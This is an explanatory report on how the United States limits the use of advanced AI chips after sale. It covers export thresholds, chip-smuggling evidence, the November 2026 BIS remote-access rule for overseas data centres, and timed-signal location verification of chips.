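# Controlling what AI chips can do after they are sold

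## Why attention moved from the buyer to the chip's later use

An AI chip is a high-end processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for data centres and used to train or run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may receive the most powerful of these chips, chiefly to limit China's access to advanced AI. A sale control is a rule on who may receive a chip, such as an export licence requirement, and it applies before delivery. A use bound applies after delivery and limits where a chip runs, for whom, for how long, how fast or on what work. It can rest on law, a contract or the hardware itself.

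Researchers and legislators began to seriously consider limits on how chips can be used after sale in 2024. By then, controls on chip sales had been in force for two years, and restricted chips were still reaching China.

### Why governments regulate through chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute (computing power, or the amount of calculation done with it). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

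Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that needs a lot of power and cooling. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure the speed, memory and communication bandwidth of each one. Its supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when the paper appeared.

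Compute is also excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the possessor can shut others out, most simply by unplugging it. Two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Software is much harder to withhold. Once a paper or program is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and the copies remain even if the original is removed. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. They consider a trained model somewhat more excludable than an algorithm because a developer can keep the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) private, but thieves can copy weights too.

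Whoever holds a chip can decide who else gets to use it. While the manufacturer still has the chip, a government can order it not to ship. Once the chip is delivered, the buyer has that power, and the government can rely only on the buyer's promises and the threat of punishment. Much of the later interest in limiting how chips are used is an attempt to keep some of that power after the sale.

### How a sale control works

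The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. An exporter must determine how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and who will receive it. The exporter needs a licence for chips above certain performance levels, and BIS decides on the application together with other agencies. The requirement also applies to chips made abroad if they contain American components or the maker used American tools or software.

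The main measure of performance is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also roughly 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length therefore keeps a seller from lowering a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. By convention, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and the count excludes the speedup from a shortcut for data with many zeros, which doubles the speed Nvidia advertises.

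The H200 is also the subject of a recent sale control that has all the usual parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for such chips to China with a case-by-case review. It works as follows:

- Performance: the chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.
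- Destination: the easier review covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes refusal when someone wants to re-export the chip to China from a third country, or to sell it to a Chinese-headquartered company somewhere else.
- End user: the exporter must certify that rules against particular users and military uses do not prohibit the transaction. It must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
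- Supply and testing: shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample before export.

The laboratory test establishes what a chip can do when it ships. Some of the other conditions cover its later use, requiring the recipient to screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. But these are promises, made in an application, about how a data centre in another country will be run.

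### What can change after delivery

The simplest change after a sale is resale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler set up a company in Malaysia, ordered from a reseller, and installed the chips in a local data centre long enough to fool inspectors before sending them to China. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the BIS roster of restricted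 organisations, but a new shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes only hours or days to set up, while exposing one and adding it to the list can take investigators years.

Through remote access, a chip's owner can rent out computing time over a network, so a customer in Beijing can train a model on hardware in Johor without any goods crossing a border. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, has described Chinese companies building billion-dollar supercomputers in countries such as Malaysia and using them through the cloud. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in either case.

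The work can also change while the owner, site and customer stay the same, because AI chips can do many kinds of work within their field. A cluster bought to answer customers' queries can later train a new model, and a scientific computing centre can take on weapons research. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but as Sastry and colleagues note, they do not identify the models inside it. The operator has to provide that information, which raises privacy problems.

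According to CNAS, neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had any reliable way to know who held exported chips or how they were using them. CNAS said this led to weak enforcement and poor targeting. Because officials could not distinguish harmless users from dangerous ones, they applied the controls to everybody above the threshold. The targeting problem would remain even if a government eliminated smuggling, and it tends to get worse over time. As chips and algorithms improve, a given dangerous capability takes less hardware each year, so a hardware control has to cover more and more products to have the same effect.

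### The evidence on smuggling

Diversion means moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that the export authorisation does not cover. Published figures often combine it with smuggling from the United States, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

The firmest evidence of smuggling comes from guilty pleas. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling AI technology out of the country. Two other businessmen were in custody, and the government had seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

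A case that became public in March 2026 is far larger, though so far it consists of allegations. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, the indictment describes about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025, of which prosecutors say about $510 million in American-assembled systems went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Liaw and Chang worked with the server maker Supermicro, which is not a defendant. Prosecutors also allege that fabricated records, staged inspections and thousands of dummy servers were used to deceive both the company's compliance staff and US officials. If that is right, visiting a data centre is a weak check on where the chips are.

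Estimates of the total vary widely:

| Estimate | Period | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | Open sources and a probabilistic model |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (90% confidence) | Indictments, press investigations and an allowance for undetected cases |

CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) presents the first estimate, by Grunewald and Tim Fist. Part of their evidence was 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied around 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, but Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

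The second estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute. It converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Its median is 660,000, roughly a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and investigative reports alone account for nearly 300,000, about the bottom of the range, so most of the uncertainty concerns undetected smuggling. The two estimates cover different periods and use different units, so the later one's higher numbers do not by themselves show that smuggling increased.

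Trade statistics provide a partial independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, and countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation, used Chinese government records and trade and corporate data to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

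Nvidia long disputed this. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg News in Taipei that there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Insider.gr's *Nvidia*. He argued that the systems were too big to divert, since one weighs nearly two tonnes and does not fit in a pocket or a backpack. But a server's weight is little obstacle to someone who ships it as ordinary freight under a false description.

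Huang's position changed in December 2026. On 1 December two House committees questioned him under oath behind closed doors, and the first accounts differ on what he conceded. According to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), an NPR report, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's. *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a written statement from Meeks that refers to "some Nvidia chips". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China and chip smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee complained that Huang would not say whether he stood by his earlier denials.

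Two days later he removed most of the doubt, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes him as placing the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". That account is convenient for Nvidia, which is under investigation over its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm that denies wrongdoing. It also fits the resale route that Grunewald described. If it is accurate, vetting Nvidia's direct customers more closely would not reach the point where the chips go missing.

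### From performance thresholds to location and use

The first US controls, in October 2022, restricted chips by arithmetic performance and by network bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded with two products for China, the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they had roughly the arithmetic performance of the restricted A100 and H100, but slower links, which put them under the limit. BIS revised the rule in October 2023 to cover both products, replacing the original criteria with simpler ones (Federal Register, 2023). BIS also extended licence requirements to dozens more countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China.

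The same revision contained an early sign of a different approach, in which the chip itself could restrict what the buyer did with it. BIS asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that it might exempt chips with such features from the controls.

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues discussed an international chip registry, physical limits on networking between chips, and remote enforcement through hardware. The same year, CNAS recommended hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that report on the chip's use or limit it. It described a location check by timed signals, a cap on fast communication between chips, and a licence that the chip uses up as it computes. CNAS thought country-level location checks were ready to implement, but that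 the more ambitious designs needed research because existing commercial security features are not generally built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

Meanwhile, the Biden administration issued the broadest sale controls so far, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and capped the computing power that most countries could receive. One purpose was to stop diversion through third countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

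That same month Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Congress still had not passed it at the start of December 2026. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also called for exploring location verification, which is any method of confirming that a chip is where its authorisation says it should be. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing of 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways round the controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A US rule of November 2026 deals with remote access, and at the end of that month Nvidia announced that it would require customers to run software that tracks its chips.

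### The kinds of use bound

Use bounds differ in the question that each one answers.

| Question | What the bound limits | Possible means |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | The country or site in which the chip runs | Timed location checks; tracking software |
| For whom? | The people and companies who may use it, including remotely | Customer screening by the data centre; licence conditions on rental |
| For how long? | The period or amount of use before someone must renew permission | An operating licence: a signed digital message without which the chip stops or slows down |
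| How fast? | The chip's speed, or its links with other chips | Throttling (deliberate slowing); caps on bandwidth between chips |
| On what? | The kind of computation | Bans on certain end uses; workload verification, which checks what the chip is doing or has done |

An answer to one of these questions may be of little use without an answer to another. A chip in Singapore would pass a location check even if it were used only to train a model for a sanctioned company.

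Limits set by law, by the supplier and in the chip also differ in who enforces them. A legal limit applies to everyone within the government's reach, but officials must first discover the breach and then find somebody they can punish, which is difficult once a shell company has dissolved. A supplier can act faster by refusing updates, support or further sales, but this leverage lasts only while the customer needs those things, and using it may conflict with the supplier's commercial interest. A mechanism in the chip can act without waiting for an investigation, but somebody still has to set its rules and hold its keys, and a customer with a motive to defeat it has physical access to the machine. Most serious proposals combine these approaches. The Chip Security Act, for instance, would legally require suppliers to put a checking function in or around the chip.

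BIS still licenses exports by performance, destination and end user, and it was still adding companies to its restricted list in late November 2026. Controls on a chip's sale and on its later use can also overlap. The January 2026 rule for the H200, for example, makes screening a data centre's future remote users a condition of the sale.

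## Export rules that follow the chip into the data centre

Since 19 November 2026, a data centre operator outside the United States can need an American export licence for chips it already owns, because of who is renting them. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule took effect on publication, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Companies must comply in the meantime, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following a recent executive order.

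### Renting before the rule

A 2023 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this still applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy restricted chips without a licence, but it seemed free to rent them from somebody else.

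National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Demand fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to sell computing time to Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably also going on to China, but Chinese firms had less reason to smuggle chips if they could rent the same computing power in apparent compliance with the law.

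The November rule has three main parts. The first adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules that BIS enforces, to cover data centres that serve restricted companies. The second requires licences for chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The third makes it harder for Chinese and some other chip designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, so it concerns manufacturing more than use. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

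### Who needs a licence under section 744.24

Somebody needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

- They export an advanced AI chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The same applies to servers that contain such chips and to related software and technology.
- The chip is for a data centre anywhere outside the United States.
- The data centre provides, or will provide, computing power to or for companies that have their headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. Country Group D:5 is the US list of 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.
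- The computing power provided to those companies exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
- The person making the export or transfer has "knowledge" of all this.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright, but the standard licence exceptions do not apply. Sellers also cannot use the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with only a little American content from US control. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller that knows of the restricted use cannot rely on *de minimis* after building an American chip into a foreign server.

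Section 744.24 applies regardless of the operator's nationality. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. But chips in a data centre on American soil have never been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from inside the United States. For example, a supplier renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company would fall under the new section if the chips were in Osaka, but not if they were in Ohio.

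### The threshold in chips

Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the relevant chips added together. If they are all the same model:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of one chip

An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so an operator can provide 757 H100s without crossing the threshold, and the 758th takes it over. National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware:

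| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low threshold for a commercial data centre. Four racks of the newest hardware in the table are enough to reach it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26,900,000 TPP a year, without a licence.

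The count also covers "linked data centers", separate facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the buildings may be far apart. Without this provision, an operator could avoid the rule by splitting a large order among several networked sites.

It is less clear whether an operator has to add its restricted customers together, though a cautious one would. WilmerHale says the count covers the access that restricted *companies* receive, which suggests that two Chinese firms renting 400 H100s each would put an operator over the limit. BIS's preamble, however, refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could mean that each customer is counted separately.

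TPP measures speed, so the sum also leaves out how long the customer rents the chips. Based on the threshold alone, renting out 757 H100s for a year needs no licence, but renting out 758 for a week does, even though the first customer gets about fifty times as much computation.

### When a chip already abroad comes to need a licence

An export licence normally concerns a shipment, but section 744.24 also applies to later events. Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country is a "transfer (in-country)", and WilmerHale quotes BIS as including a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use". A change in how a chip is used can therefore count as a transfer even if the chip stays in its rack and keeps the same owner.

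Whoever makes the change needs the licence. This can be the data centre's owner or operator, and according to Morrison Foerster it does not matter whether they took part in the original export. An operator that bought its chips second-hand from a local company and never dealt with an American supplier could therefore still need a licence.

Suppose an operator in Japan has 2,000 H100s at one site and rents 500 of them to a company with its headquarters in China. The aggregate TPP is 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000, which is below the 12,000,000 threshold, so section 744.24 does not require a licence. A year later the operator rents the company another 300 H100s at a second, linked site. These add 4,749,600, which brings the total to 12,665,600. That is 665,600 over the threshold, the equivalent of about 42 H100s.

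Who has to apply depends on where the 300 chips came from. If the operator orders them for this contract, a supplier that knows about the contract needs a licence before shipping them. If they were already at the second site, serving Japanese customers, there is no shipment to license, and the operator needs authorisation before it reassigns them.

The rule appears to cover the first 500 chips as well, because the restricted use is providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP and all 800 chips contribute to that total. If so, the operator would need permission to keep using chips that it had lawfully rented to the same customer for a year. If the two sites were not linked, neither would exceed the threshold, and section 744.24 would not apply. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the computing that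 serves restricted customers from the rest.

BIS now also says that an older rule, section 744.23 from 2023, requires a licence when a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the total compute. In this example, the Chinese company began with 500 of the 2,000 chips, or 25%. If the first site had held only 900 chips, the company's share would have been 56%. On BIS's reading, the supplier would then have needed a licence for the original sale if it knew of the arrangement, even though the 500 chips reach only about two-thirds of the new 12,000,000 threshold. An operator that checks only that threshold could miss the older requirement.

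### What sellers and operators must find out

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. A seller therefore cannot avoid the rule just because nobody told it outright who would rent the chips.

To show that it lacks knowledge of a restricted use, a seller is also expected by BIS to obtain information about how the foreign data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to hand that information over. National Law Review describes this as two layers of due diligence, because the seller has to know its customer's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a restricted use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.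 A data centre with poor records may therefore have trouble buying chips even if none of its customers is Chinese.

BIS wants sellers' checks to show whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. This is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese investor with a minority stake in a Singaporean company may not make a licence necessary, but the operator should still know about the investor. BIS says the purpose is to keep companies from escaping the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

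Operators must also find out who benefits from the work. Suppose a Singaporean AI company with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese retailer. The customer looks unrestricted, but the computing is for a restricted company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule "looks through the direct customer" and covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them.

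The second possibility could be hard to measure. The threshold is simple to apply when an operator reserves whole chips for one tenant, but a company that provides a model over the internet may use the same chips to answer requests from thousands of customers, with the Chinese share changing by the minute. TPP measures the speed of the chips and does not by itself show how much of it to attribute to each user.

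Some of the duties continue after delivery. A seller that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS authorisation, and that the recipient must follow the EAR's customer-screening guidance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) recommends that suppliers check whether their procedures can detect changes in use after delivery, because many companies examine customers only at the time of sale. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing agreements to buy data centre capacity may not entitle operators to the information they now need.

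BIS can also require a licence for specified items going to a particular recipient or destination, either by writing to a company or by amending the regulations. A company that receives such a letter can no longer say it was unaware of the risk.

These duties discourage operators from staying silent, but they are less effective against customers that give false answers. A shell company registered in Singapore can supply proper incorporation papers and name a local director, just as it can when buying chips. The seller's liability depends on what it knew or had reason to suspect, and well-prepared false records can satisfy a careful reviewer.

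### The exemption for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply when the data centre provides computing power only for a "commercial recommender system". WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A typical example is a model that chooses which videos a social media user sees next. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Anyone who relies on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS.

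The exemption does not cover systems that generate content. A Chinese online retailer could rent 5,000 H100s abroad to decide which products to show its customers, but its supplier would need a licence if the same chips also ran a chatbot that answered questions about the products. Many companies now combine the two functions, and Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) says the exemption excludes recommender systems that incorporate generative models.

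The exemption is the one place in section 744.24 where the type of computation decides whether someone needs a licence. It is also difficult to check, because a customer could switch the same H100s from ranking videos to training a language model by changing the software. BIS would have the report of exclusive use, but someone would have to examine the workload to verify it.

### The 90 days for existing operators, and the penalties

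Many data centres were already renting chips to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Any that provide "significant" computing power to restricted companies and want to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date. Applying does not appear to be enough, so an operator could apply promptly and still miss the deadline if BIS has not decided. Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

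Lawyers have found this provision hard to interpret. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not specifically define "significant" here, though it seems to mean more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS also does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This matters for an operator whose chips arrived years ago and whose contracts have not changed, since it has made no new export or transfer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

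The stated penalty for missing the deadline is that the operator will "face future export restrictions", which could be more serious for a data centre business than a fine. An American agency may struggle to collect a fine from a company in Jakarta or seize its servers, but the company needs a steady supply of new chips, and the rules also cover advanced chips made outside the United States. If BIS restricts exports to the company, suppliers that want to keep their own access to American technology will stop selling to it.

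BIS says it may also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them. It is watching for governments that tolerate evasion, and says possible responses include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. An operator's risk therefore depends partly on its government, which may not want to lose access to chips for the sake of one company's Chinese contracts.

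These threats have much less force against an operator that already has all the hardware it wants, or can replace it with Chinese chips.

### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The licence requirement is mainly a sale control, but it supports section 744.24 because BIS can examine the operator before the chips arrive.

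When BIS reviews an application, it considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The official summary does not list the Emirates among the five countries.

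A recipient is exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the transactions each month. According to National Law Review, each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the licence requirement in section 744.24, so the American company still needs a licence if it rents too much computing power to Chinese customers.

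The monthly reports would give BIS a record of the chips that American-owned operators receive in these countries. They would not show who rents the chips afterwards, except where the supplier already knows of additional end users.

### The dispute over legal authority

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which clearly lets it control chip shipments. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act also lets BIS control a foreign company that rents out computing time on chips it already has.

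The main evidence against BIS is its own earlier guidance, which cloud companies have relied on for years. In it, BIS said that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale considers the new rule a significant exception to that guidance.

A BIS policy statement of May 2025 also suggests that renting chips to Chinese companies on a large scale did not already require a licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS probably would not have tied its warning to these particular uses if all such large-scale rentals had already needed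 a licence.

BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. The outgoing Congress described the bill as an expansion of statutory authority. WilmerHale infers that BIS supported the bill because it considered existing law insufficient.

In the new rule, BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS relies on the wording of the 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. On this reading, a chip that a data centre buys to serve one Chinese company is for that company, even though the data centre owns it. BIS can also argue that it is still regulating a physical item. The EAR already treat a change in an exported item's use as a transfer, and the definition does not require the item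 to move.

The two readings lead to different results for rentals before November 2026. If BIS is right, some of them have been illegal since 2023 because the customer was using more than half of a data centre's compute. BIS says that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. National Law Review treats BIS's reading as a retroactive ban and points out that the 2023 text did not expressly mention computing services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026) says that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access through third countries. An operator that discloses old Chinese contracts would therefore be accepting an interpretation that it might defeat in court, but keeping quiet could look like concealment if BIS prevails.

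The legal case for the rule is strongest against a seller that ships new chips knowing what the data centre will do with them. The seller is making an export, and BIS has long set conditions on exports based on their end use, so this part of section 744.24 does not depend on treating a cloud service as an export. The case is weaker against an operator that received its chips lawfully and later signs a Chinese customer, because the only new event is the sale of a service. The claim about conduct since 2023 is weaker still, because BIS said something different in the meantime.

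The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The Act would largely settle whether BIS can regulate remote access in future, but not necessarily whether it had that power over past rentals. Companies accused of old violations could cite the Act's passage as evidence that BIS had lacked the power before.

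Members of the administration also disagreed about the rule. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies were divided over whether to issue the rule.

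### What the rule leaves open

BIS wants to prevent restricted companies from training and running advanced models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or espionage, but section 744.24 uses the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power as proxies for how dangerous the work is. Apart from the recommender exemption, its restrictions do not depend on what the customer computes.

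These substitutes will often cover harmless uses and miss risky ones. A Chinese retailer that rents 800 H100s for a customer-service chatbot would bring its supplier under the licence requirement, but a Chinese company that rents 700 to train a model for finding software vulnerabilities would not, although older controls on military and weapons uses might apply. Section 744.24 would not limit a Japanese company with no connection to a restricted country, even if it rented 50,000 for either purpose.

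A customer may also be able to exceed the threshold in total by renting from several operators. If three unrelated companies each provide 700 H100s at unlinked sites, the customer has 2,100 chips but no operator crosses the threshold. The customer could not easily train one large model across all three sites without connecting them, which might make them count as linked data centres. But it could run separate experiments at each site, or serve a finished model from all of them. The operators would not necessarily know about each other.

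After delivery, the rule requires only paperwork: licences, notices, customer checks and reports. If an operator gives an installed chip to a new customer, BIS will normally learn of it only if somebody tells the agency or an investigator finds out.

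## Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials regularly check on chips abroad without relying on somebody to report a problem. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer, so most proposals instead time a message sent over a network. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification, after the "ping" that engineers use to test a connection.

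### How a timed check works

The method needs a server, called a landmark, at a known and secure location, and a chip that can prove its identity. Modern data-centre GPUs can do this through attestation, in which a device produces a cryptographically signed statement of its identity or state. Each chip contains a secret key, and the manufacturer keeps a matching public key. Only the secret key can produce that chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature is genuine.

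A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks it against the public key.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new and random because otherwise someone could have the chip sign it in advance and store the answer near the landmark. The landmark measures time using only its own clock, so changing the chip's clock doesn't affect the result.

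Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The message has to go out and come back, so:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. It is probably much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment take up some of the 10 milliseconds, and cables rarely follow a straight line. A radio link carries signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a regulator worried about a smuggler with such a link would use 300 km per millisecond instead, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

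Suppose a licence says that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and there is a landmark in neighbouring Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. If the chip replies to the landmark within 12 milliseconds, it is at most 1,200 km away by fibre, or 1,800 km by radio, so it cannot be in Hainan. The signal takes about a quarter of a millisecond to travel from Singapore to Johor and back, which leaves more than 11 milliseconds for signing and network delays.

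The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border, even assuming that signals travel no faster than they do in fibre. Signing the number could take longer than that.

### Using several landmarks

Timing a signal between a chip and one reference server shows only that the chip is somewhere inside a circle around that server. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes a full system that would time signals between the chip and several reference servers around the world. The chip must then be where all the circles overlap.

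If two landmarks 1,500 km apart each receive a reply in 10 milliseconds, their circles each have a radius of 1,000 km and overlap in a lens about 500 km wide and 1,300 km long. A third landmark off to one side could cut off much of the lens. Landmarks close to the authorised site help most, because their circles can be small.

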